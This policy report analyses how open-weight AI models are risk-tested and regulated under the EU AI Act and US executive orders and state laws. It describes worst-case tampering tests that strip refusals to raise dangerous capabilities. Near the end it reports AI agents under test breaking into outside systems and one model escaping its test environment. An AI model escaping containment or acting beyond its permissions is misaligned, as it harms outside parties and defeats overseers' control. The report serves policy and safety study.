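A model crosses the risk threshold when its environment, potential attackers and capability together create more danger than society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment riskier, because nobody can monitor every copy. It also gives access at once to all four groups of attackers that Tse and colleagues distinguish: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. This broad access is the main reason the framework recommends a lower capability threshold for open release.

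Lowering the threshold for open models can count the same risk twice. If a developer measures Heron as released, at 20 tasks, a lower threshold can allow for what users will add through fine-tuning. If it has already measured the fine-tuned version, at 65, lowering the threshold for the same reason makes the rule stricter than intended. Some reduction may still make sense because more people can reach an open model and nobody monitors them. A regulator would have to specify which version the threshold applies to, and the framework doesn't give a number for either.

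Tse and colleagues suggest that better collective defences might allow higher thresholds over time. Defenders as well as attackers can download open weights, adapt them and run them on their own systems, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model may be tolerable in one society and too dangerous in another. This distinction is hard to apply to open weights, which people can download in well-prepared and badly prepared countries alike.

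The framework recommends retesting the affected parts whenever the training data, training method, tools or form of release changes materially. This would stop a developer from relying on old results when it makes a hosted model available for download. The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk, though DeepSeek's tiers include it. It relies on overall judgment instead of separate pass marks, which gives developers, including its co-author Z.AI, considerable freedom in applying it.

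### Which attacker to test for

The result of a worst-case test depends heavily on the attacker the testers assume. If the limit were 60 tasks, Heron would score 55 and pass when the attacker only removed its refusals, but score 65 and fail when a team trained it further. A law that sets a limit without describing the attacker leaves this choice to the tester.

In June 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposed that developers describe the attacker before they begin. The paper, originally a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It divides an attacker's profile into six attributes, each with several levels:

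- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the field;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure;
- money;
- the time available.

Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers write down their analysis plan before they see the data. Recording the attacker in advance makes it harder for a developer to choose a weaker one after a bad result. It would also make tests easier to compare. If one company assumes a lone novice with a month and another assumes a funded laboratory with a year, their scores measure different risks.

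The gpt-oss study shows why the description of the attacker matters. Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skill and budget, as METR had urged, but OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up may spend more on biology than any criminal would, even though it intends no harm.

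Zhang's profiles draw on published research about terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but they don't settle how strong an attacker a rule should be designed for. A rule designed for a very strong attacker would keep more of the useful models private, while one designed for a weak attacker would allow more of the dangerous ones to be released. Choosing between those errors is as much a political decision as a technical one.

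### Whether such testing is pointless

Testing a model before release may be of little use if the tests only count refusals, since users can remove those afterward. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study with the non-profit FAR.AI in which researchers successfully tampered with all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tried. A good refusal score for any of these models would have offered little protection.

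Worst-case testing avoids much of this problem because the testers modify the model themselves to see how far its capabilities can be raised. The gains vary. Modifying gpt-oss raised its score on one biology test from zero to above the expert estimate, but hardly changed its performance in cybersecurity. OpenAI could not have learned this by testing only the unmodified model.

A harder version of the objection is that attackers may find better methods in a year's time, when the weights are still in circulation. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons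 of mass destruction.

These limits weaken a reassuring test result more than an alarming one. If testers with a limited budget get dangerous help from a model, real attackers probably can too, and the developer still has time to keep the weights private. If the testers find nothing, the developer knows only that this team failed with these methods. A rule can allow for this by requiring a margin between the measured score and the threshold. Testing also keeps safe models from being banned on suspicion alone. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that testing, rather than a decision made in advance, should establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

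### Making the weights themselves safer

A developer that expects a bad result can try to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Filtering the training data has worked best so far. Casper reports that removing biohazard material made a model about ten times more resistant to tampering than earlier methods applied after training did. Studies cited by Tse and colleagues found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

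The gpt-oss results are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found similar scores in biology. This shows that a developer cannot assume its filtering worked without testing the finished model. It does not contradict the work Casper describes, because halving the data on a broad subject is much milder than removing specific hazardous texts.

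Filtering dangerous facts out of the training data also doesn't stop a model from using them if someone supplies the relevant document, and many current systems can search the web. Researchers don't know precisely which texts produce which abilities, so a filter may miss dangerous material or remove useful science.

Tamper resistance means training a finished model so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Ideally, removing them would take nearly as much work as training a new model. Casper says the best current methods usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Tse and colleagues add that flawed evaluations have made some safeguards look more durable than they were. A regulator should therefore give little credit for tamper resistance unless independent testers have tried to defeat it.

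Modular training confines selected abilities to parts of the model that the developer can remove before release. A company could then publish a model that writes software and answers medical questions while withholding the part trained on dangerous virology. Amodei cites work on this by Anthropic and AE Studio as promising, and Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether it can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated the approach only at small scale. It would be hardest to apply where the useful and dangerous skills are nearly the same, as with finding and exploiting software flaws.

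Casper also mentions split deployment, in which the developer publishes most of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. The developer keeps some control, but users again depend on the developer and lose much of what they wanted from a download.

### What a test costs and who can run it

There are few public figures on what evaluations cost. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists computing power, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment among the burdens of a required evaluation. The paper it describes, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), calls for researchers to record how burdensome their tests are as well as how effective, so that regulators can compare the tests.

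The attacker in the gpt-oss study has a seven-figure budget for computing time, meaning between $1 million and $10 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about three weeks. With specialist staff and outside reviewers, a test on this scale would probably cost several million dollars. Wallace and colleagues did not publish what they spent. A developer that only removed refusals and ran existing tests could spend far less.

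A $3 million test adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $300 million to train, but 60% to the cost of a strong model trained for $5 million. As capable models become cheaper to build, the price of thorough testing matters more to a developer's decision to publish.

The time needed is also uncertain. OpenAI released gpt-oss no more than five weeks after announcing the July delay, but it had already developed its method and tried it on o4-mini. It allowed 14 business days, or nearly three weeks, for outside recommendations. An experienced developer might therefore need one to three months from the first experiments to a decision. A developer that had to create its own tests would need longer.

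Expertise may be harder to obtain than computing power. For one biology test, OpenAI had specialists with doctorates write up more than 100 laboratory protocols that they had used and that were not online. It kept 52 of them and recruited 12 other experts to provide a human baseline. The project also needed engineers who could train a large model without damaging it. OpenAI used its own training system, which it described as leading the field.

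If developers are allowed to test their own models, a company with a weak testing team could get a better result than one with a strong team, because it would find less. Shared methods and independent testers would reduce this advantage, but outside testers need access to the full weights, which developers guard closely before release.

The candidates include METR, SecureBio, other specialist organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the European Union's new network of model evaluators, which its AI Office intends mainly for enforcement, could be extended to develop methods for open-weight models. They want institutes in different countries to share expertise, because a model published in one country is available in all of them.

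No such network could test every model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that there are thousands of open-weight models, that new ones appear continually and that tampering tests need especially large amounts of computing power. Regulators could start with a screening test that needs little computing power and require the full exercise only when a model with its refusals removed comes near the limit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* supports a similar approach, saying that a regulator should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. To apply that principle, researchers would first have to show that the screening test catches the same dangerous models as the full exercise.

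## The European Union's threshold and its exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is the main law in force that combines a threshold for advanced models with an exemption for open ones. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, so a Chinese or American developer can be a provider without an office in Europe.

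The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which alone enforces this part of the Act, will base its enforcement on them.

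### Four duties, two of which open models escape

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

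Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Act exempts providers of qualifying open models from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. Lawmakers reasoned that open models support research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the two copyright-related duties still apply.

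| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
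| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption saves developers of open models paperwork but not the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities, because developers of closed models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to do that testing either.

### Which models count as open

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. The European Commission also accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, and it lets developers verify users' identities for security if they do not discriminate unfairly.

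A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading even the smallest Llama model does not qualify. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss have standard open-source licences without such a limit.

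The provider also must not make money from access to the model. Charging businesses while letting academics use the model free counts as monetisation, as does offering it only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. Selling optional support or a premium version is allowed if the open model works without it. A provider can therefore publish a model's weights, sell access to a hosted copy and still qualify, as long as customers may run the model elsewhere.

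### The systemic-risk line

An open model loses its exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The legal test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold is relative, and the European Commission expects it to change as models improve. In practice, classification depends mostly on a fixed compute threshold, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

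The computation counted toward the threshold includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. A developer that distils a smaller model from a larger one need not count the computation used to train the larger model, so the distilled model can stay far below the threshold.

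A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the line. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the line. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
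- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. That chapter covers the same four risk areas as DeepSeek's later release policy, with radiological and nuclear weapons added. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and release a model only if it meets them. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time of release but do not have to wait for approval.

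Özcan and colleagues note that, for open-weight models, the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

### Rebutting the presumption and designating a model

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts. The European Commission considers the model's actual or expected abilities and how far it exceeds the threshold. The Commission does not exempt a model because it has safeguards, since in its view the risk still exists and the provider must continue to manage it.

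The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. An open-weight developer planning a quick release therefore has reason to make its case during training. If the developer waits until the model is finished, it must either do the extra work the duties require or hold back the weights until it has an answer.

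The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

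A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission considers whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses a threshold of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification.

Consider Qwen2.5-32B, the Alibaba model that DeepSeek fine-tuned in January 2025. Its original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the line for a modifier is about 1.2 × 10^24. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. If each had 10,000 tokens, which is an assumption, one pass through them would take:

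6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.13% of the threshold, so DeepSeek would have needed about 750 times as much data to reach it. A company that adapts a model to its own contracts or medical notes will usually use far less data than DeepSeek. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without becoming providers.

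The fine-tuned Qwen model still beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics. Because the one-third limit is only indicative, the Commission could decide that even a modification that used little compute had changed a model significantly.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it must use a fixed threshold instead. This threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B to put its threshold for modifiers at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Meta had kept that information secret, its customers might have faced a threshold just over a quarter as high.

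Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary model has to document only their own changes and data. If the original model posed systemic risk, they take on the full set of duties, including risk evaluation and notification. The rules also leave a gap for models just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so by that measure neither company has to treat the model as a systemic risk.

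### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but it did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

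Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These include Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and the original R1. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the extension does not cover it. The Commission does not expect providers to retrain older models where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps in their copyright policies and data summaries.

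The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The Commission did not publish a full list, so it is unclear how many recipients were open-weight developers.

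The requests followed a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into outside systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after further questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. A recall of an open-weight model would reach only the official downloads.

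Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further by evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. The signatories want officials to be able to verify what providers report about compute and test results. Developers currently estimate for themselves whether their models cross the threshold.

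Checking those claims takes staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The EU has also been testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can and cannot do. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) describes the tests as part of the EU's response to cybersecurity risks from AI, so they are not evidence of a case against any developer.

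### The dispute over 10^25

The Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, to keep it in line with the state of the art. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models, including work on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

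By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Raising it to the American figure of 10^26 would free Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk. Meta would then no longer have to do the extra testing and reporting for the model, unless the Commission designated it. Meta would still have to provide the ordinary documentation, because the model's licence does not qualify as open.

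### Which open-weight models lie above the line

Published training figures allow rough estimates of the compute used to train the best-known models of 2024 and 2025. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips but no exact token count. The Commission's alternative method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in training. With the 50% share that the Commission assumes in its examples, the result is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

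| Open-weight model | Published training figures | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100 hours | 3.7 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
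| Kimi K2 | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below |

The estimates leave out most later training and any private synthetic data. Both count toward the threshold, but they would have to at least double the totals for another model to exceed it. The four models below the threshold include gpt-oss and the models that OpenAI compared with it in August 2025, or their base models. These were among the strongest open-weight models at the time. By these estimates, the presumption did not require anyone to run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI chose to run.

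Commentary sometimes gives a different threshold. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such threshold.

### Who signed the Code and who kept models out of Europe

Both open and closed developers have signed the Code. By August 2025 the signatories included Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic, several of which publish weights. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But Meta, then the best-known American open-weight developer, refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. It objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

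No major Chinese developer was among those first signatories. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* reports that Chinese model developers were also not among the roughly 190 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026. Companies that don't sign the general-purpose Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

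A few developers have used their licences to keep models out of the EU. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 with two models that could interpret images, and withheld the rights to them from people living in the EU and companies based there. The licence for Llama 4 had a similar exclusion in 2025. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU from the licence for its open-weight model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024.

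The compute threshold explains these decisions poorly. Meta let Europeans use Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold, but not the smaller Llama 3.2 image model, which it built on a text model that took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Hunyuan-Large was also below the threshold, with 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The companies made these decisions before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, though they may have acted in anticipation.

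Data protection law is a more likely cause in Meta's case. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts at the request of the Irish data protection authority. A month later it said it would withhold its upcoming image models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Press reports traced the decision to uncertainty about training on European users' data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Tencent gave no comparable explanation. The Act's copyright and data-summary duties, which apply far below 10^25 FLOP, might also deter developers.

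If a developer clearly bars use of its model in the EU and another company builds it into a product for the European market, the Commission treats the second company, rather than the developer, as the model's provider. That company may then have to provide documentation for a model it did not train, and the licence still does not permit the use.

### A game-theoretic model of openness rules

The EU's exemption is meant partly to encourage developers to open their models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine when such a rule works. The paper's threshold sets how open a model must be to earn an exemption, unlike a capability threshold, which triggers duties.

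The game has two players. A generalist has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist may fine-tune it for a particular field. The regulator first announces an openness threshold, θ, between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and a penalty, p, for models that fall short of it. The penalty stands for the cost of complying with duties that open models are exempt from. The players bargain over how to share revenue, the generalist decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist pays more of the cost of running it.

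Opening the model costs the generalist revenue and some preparation, but brings a better reputation and lower hosting bills. The generalist prefers meeting the threshold to keeping the model closed when:

p > θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, which also determines the cost of preparing an open release, and α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ. Per unit of performance, the reputational gain from openness is ε and the cost of running the model is c. The expression in brackets is the net cost of opening the model completely, and θ is the fraction of that cost needed to qualify.

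Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. The brackets then come to 1.39. With a threshold of 0.5, the generalist will open the model that far if the penalty is above about 0.70. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the penalty must be above 1.11. If the model performs five times as well both before and after fine-tuning, the penalty needed at the 0.5 threshold rises to about 3.5, because the generalist has more revenue to lose.

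The main result is that a rule's effect depends on how good the model already is. For a weak model, a moderate penalty can leave both players better off, because the specialist's improvements create more revenue to share. For a stronger model, it can shift income from the generalist to the specialist and encourage further improvement. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, so both players lose and openness doesn't increase. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

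Qiu and colleagues assume that greater openness and performance are generally good, and they leave out safety risks and competition between several generalists. They also represent openness on a single scale, whereas the EU applies separate tests to the licence, the business model and the published information.

In the EU's case, θ corresponds to those tests and p to the cost of the documentation and the representative. That cost is probably small beside the revenue from a successful closed model, so the condition suggests that developers will seldom open such a model to gain the exemption. Above the systemic-risk threshold, the exemption offers no incentive, because the provider owes the same duties whether the model is open or closed and p cancels out of the comparison.

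## Voluntary review, state laws and bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. It has a voluntary federal review, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and a few states have disclosure laws that treat publishing weights like any other release. Several bills in Congress would let the government block a release.

### The 2024 advice to monitor and wait

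In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that later American laws and bills have copied. The order also requested the NTIA report on open weights, published in July 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also argued that a ban would keep researchers and officials from gathering the evidence they needed for a later decision.

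NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks and choose at least one warning sign for each, with a threshold and a set of possible responses. If a warning sign reached its threshold, the government would consider acting. The possible responses included better spam filters against fraudulent emails, limits on access to hazardous data and, most restrictively, licensing before release. The agency said limits on weights should require significant evidence of risk because they would burden the whole open-weight ecosystem.

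Officials were also to track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction works best within that period. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, so an agency that took half a year to write its first regulations could finish after open-weight models had caught up.

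The report recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and make the results public where possible. It warned against choosing these models by size alone. Biden's order defined potentially dangerous models partly by a parameter count in the tens of billions, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the federal government did not return in earnest to testing models before release until 2026.

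### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as voluntary but a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The order uses a capability threshold. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency must develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". They then decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

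A developer that takes part goes through four steps:

1. It approaches the government about a model still in development.
2. The agencies determine whether the model is a covered frontier model.
3. If it is, the developer gives them access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

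The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, the order disclaims any requirement for a licence or clearance to develop, publish, release or distribute new models, which is broad enough to include publishing weights. Mondaq adds that the review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government also has other ways to stop a release, and that month it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

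Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be covered. Suppose Heron, the invented open-weight model, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and is very good at hacking. Its developer would know that a compute threshold of 10^26 operations exempts Heron, but could learn whether Heron meets the classified threshold only by asking the government. A model with weak hacking skills and expert knowledge of virology would presumably escape designation, since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

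The partner stage suits closed models best, because their developers can give customers access gradually and revoke it. It is also possible with open weights, as Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 showed, but the developer would have to wait up to 30 days, and then longer while its partners worked with the model.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in early August 2026, around the end of the order's 60-day period for setting up the framework, that open-weight models from US companies were exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) takes the exclusion to cover Chinese models too. The difference matters because American start-ups and larger companies use Chinese models widely, but outsiders cannot tell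 which account is right without the framework's text.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign was aimed at officials' suggestions that they might restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks it was right to oppose a ban on open models but "overshot its mark" because its success also spared these models a safety review.

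MacCarthy bases the argument for including open models on recent incidents. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting Meta test it less rigorously because it will be open. Cybersecurity researchers also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Both failures occurred without anyone having tampered with the model, and such failures have little to do with who holds the weights.

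Supporters of open models say they help competition and companies that need to adapt a model, and MacCarthy accepts this. Two other arguments concern the review itself. One is that testing achieves nothing when users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards by distilling or fine-tuning it. But a company that offers fine-tuning can watch what its customers do, while a person with the weights can work unobserved. Worst-case testing like OpenAI's on gpt-oss is a better answer, because the result doesn't depend on safeguards that users will remove.

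The other argument is that nobody could enforce a ban after a bad result. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen card numbers. That would probably deter most companies, and the largest models need hardware that few people own. It would be less effective against a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group. Peng has a point here, because the burden of a ban falls on the companies that obey it.

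Even a review that covers only closed models could help the government predict what open models will be able to do some months later, provided closed models gain dangerous abilities first. NTIA proposed a similar approach in 2024. But testing a closed model doesn't show what a particular open model could do after someone retrains it. It also gives no warning when an open model is better than any other model at one skill.

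The exclusion might lead a few companies to publish weights to avoid the review, but it is unlikely to decide many cases, because a 30-day delay matters little compared with the income a company may give up by letting others run its best model. If the review included open weights, companies waiting to download a model would wait at most a month longer before the partner stage. A month is between a seventh and a quarter of the time by which open models now lag behind closed models on cyber tasks.

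### Whether the exclusion still applies

Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describe the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that companies signed on 29 September 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in early December the White House's AI task force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

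Several of these companies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish weights, so the auditors' work may extend to open models. The commitment to hire an auditor applies to a company and doesn't replace the June order, which concerns government access to a particular model. Developers outside the six, such as Reflection AI, have made no such commitment under the accord.

*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were still keeping the framework's contents private. The exclusion reported in August may still apply, or officials may have dropped it without saying so. A company deciding whether to build on the next American open-weight model therefore cannot tell whether the government will have seen it first.

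### State laws

Before California settled on disclosure, its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

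SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has applied since January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

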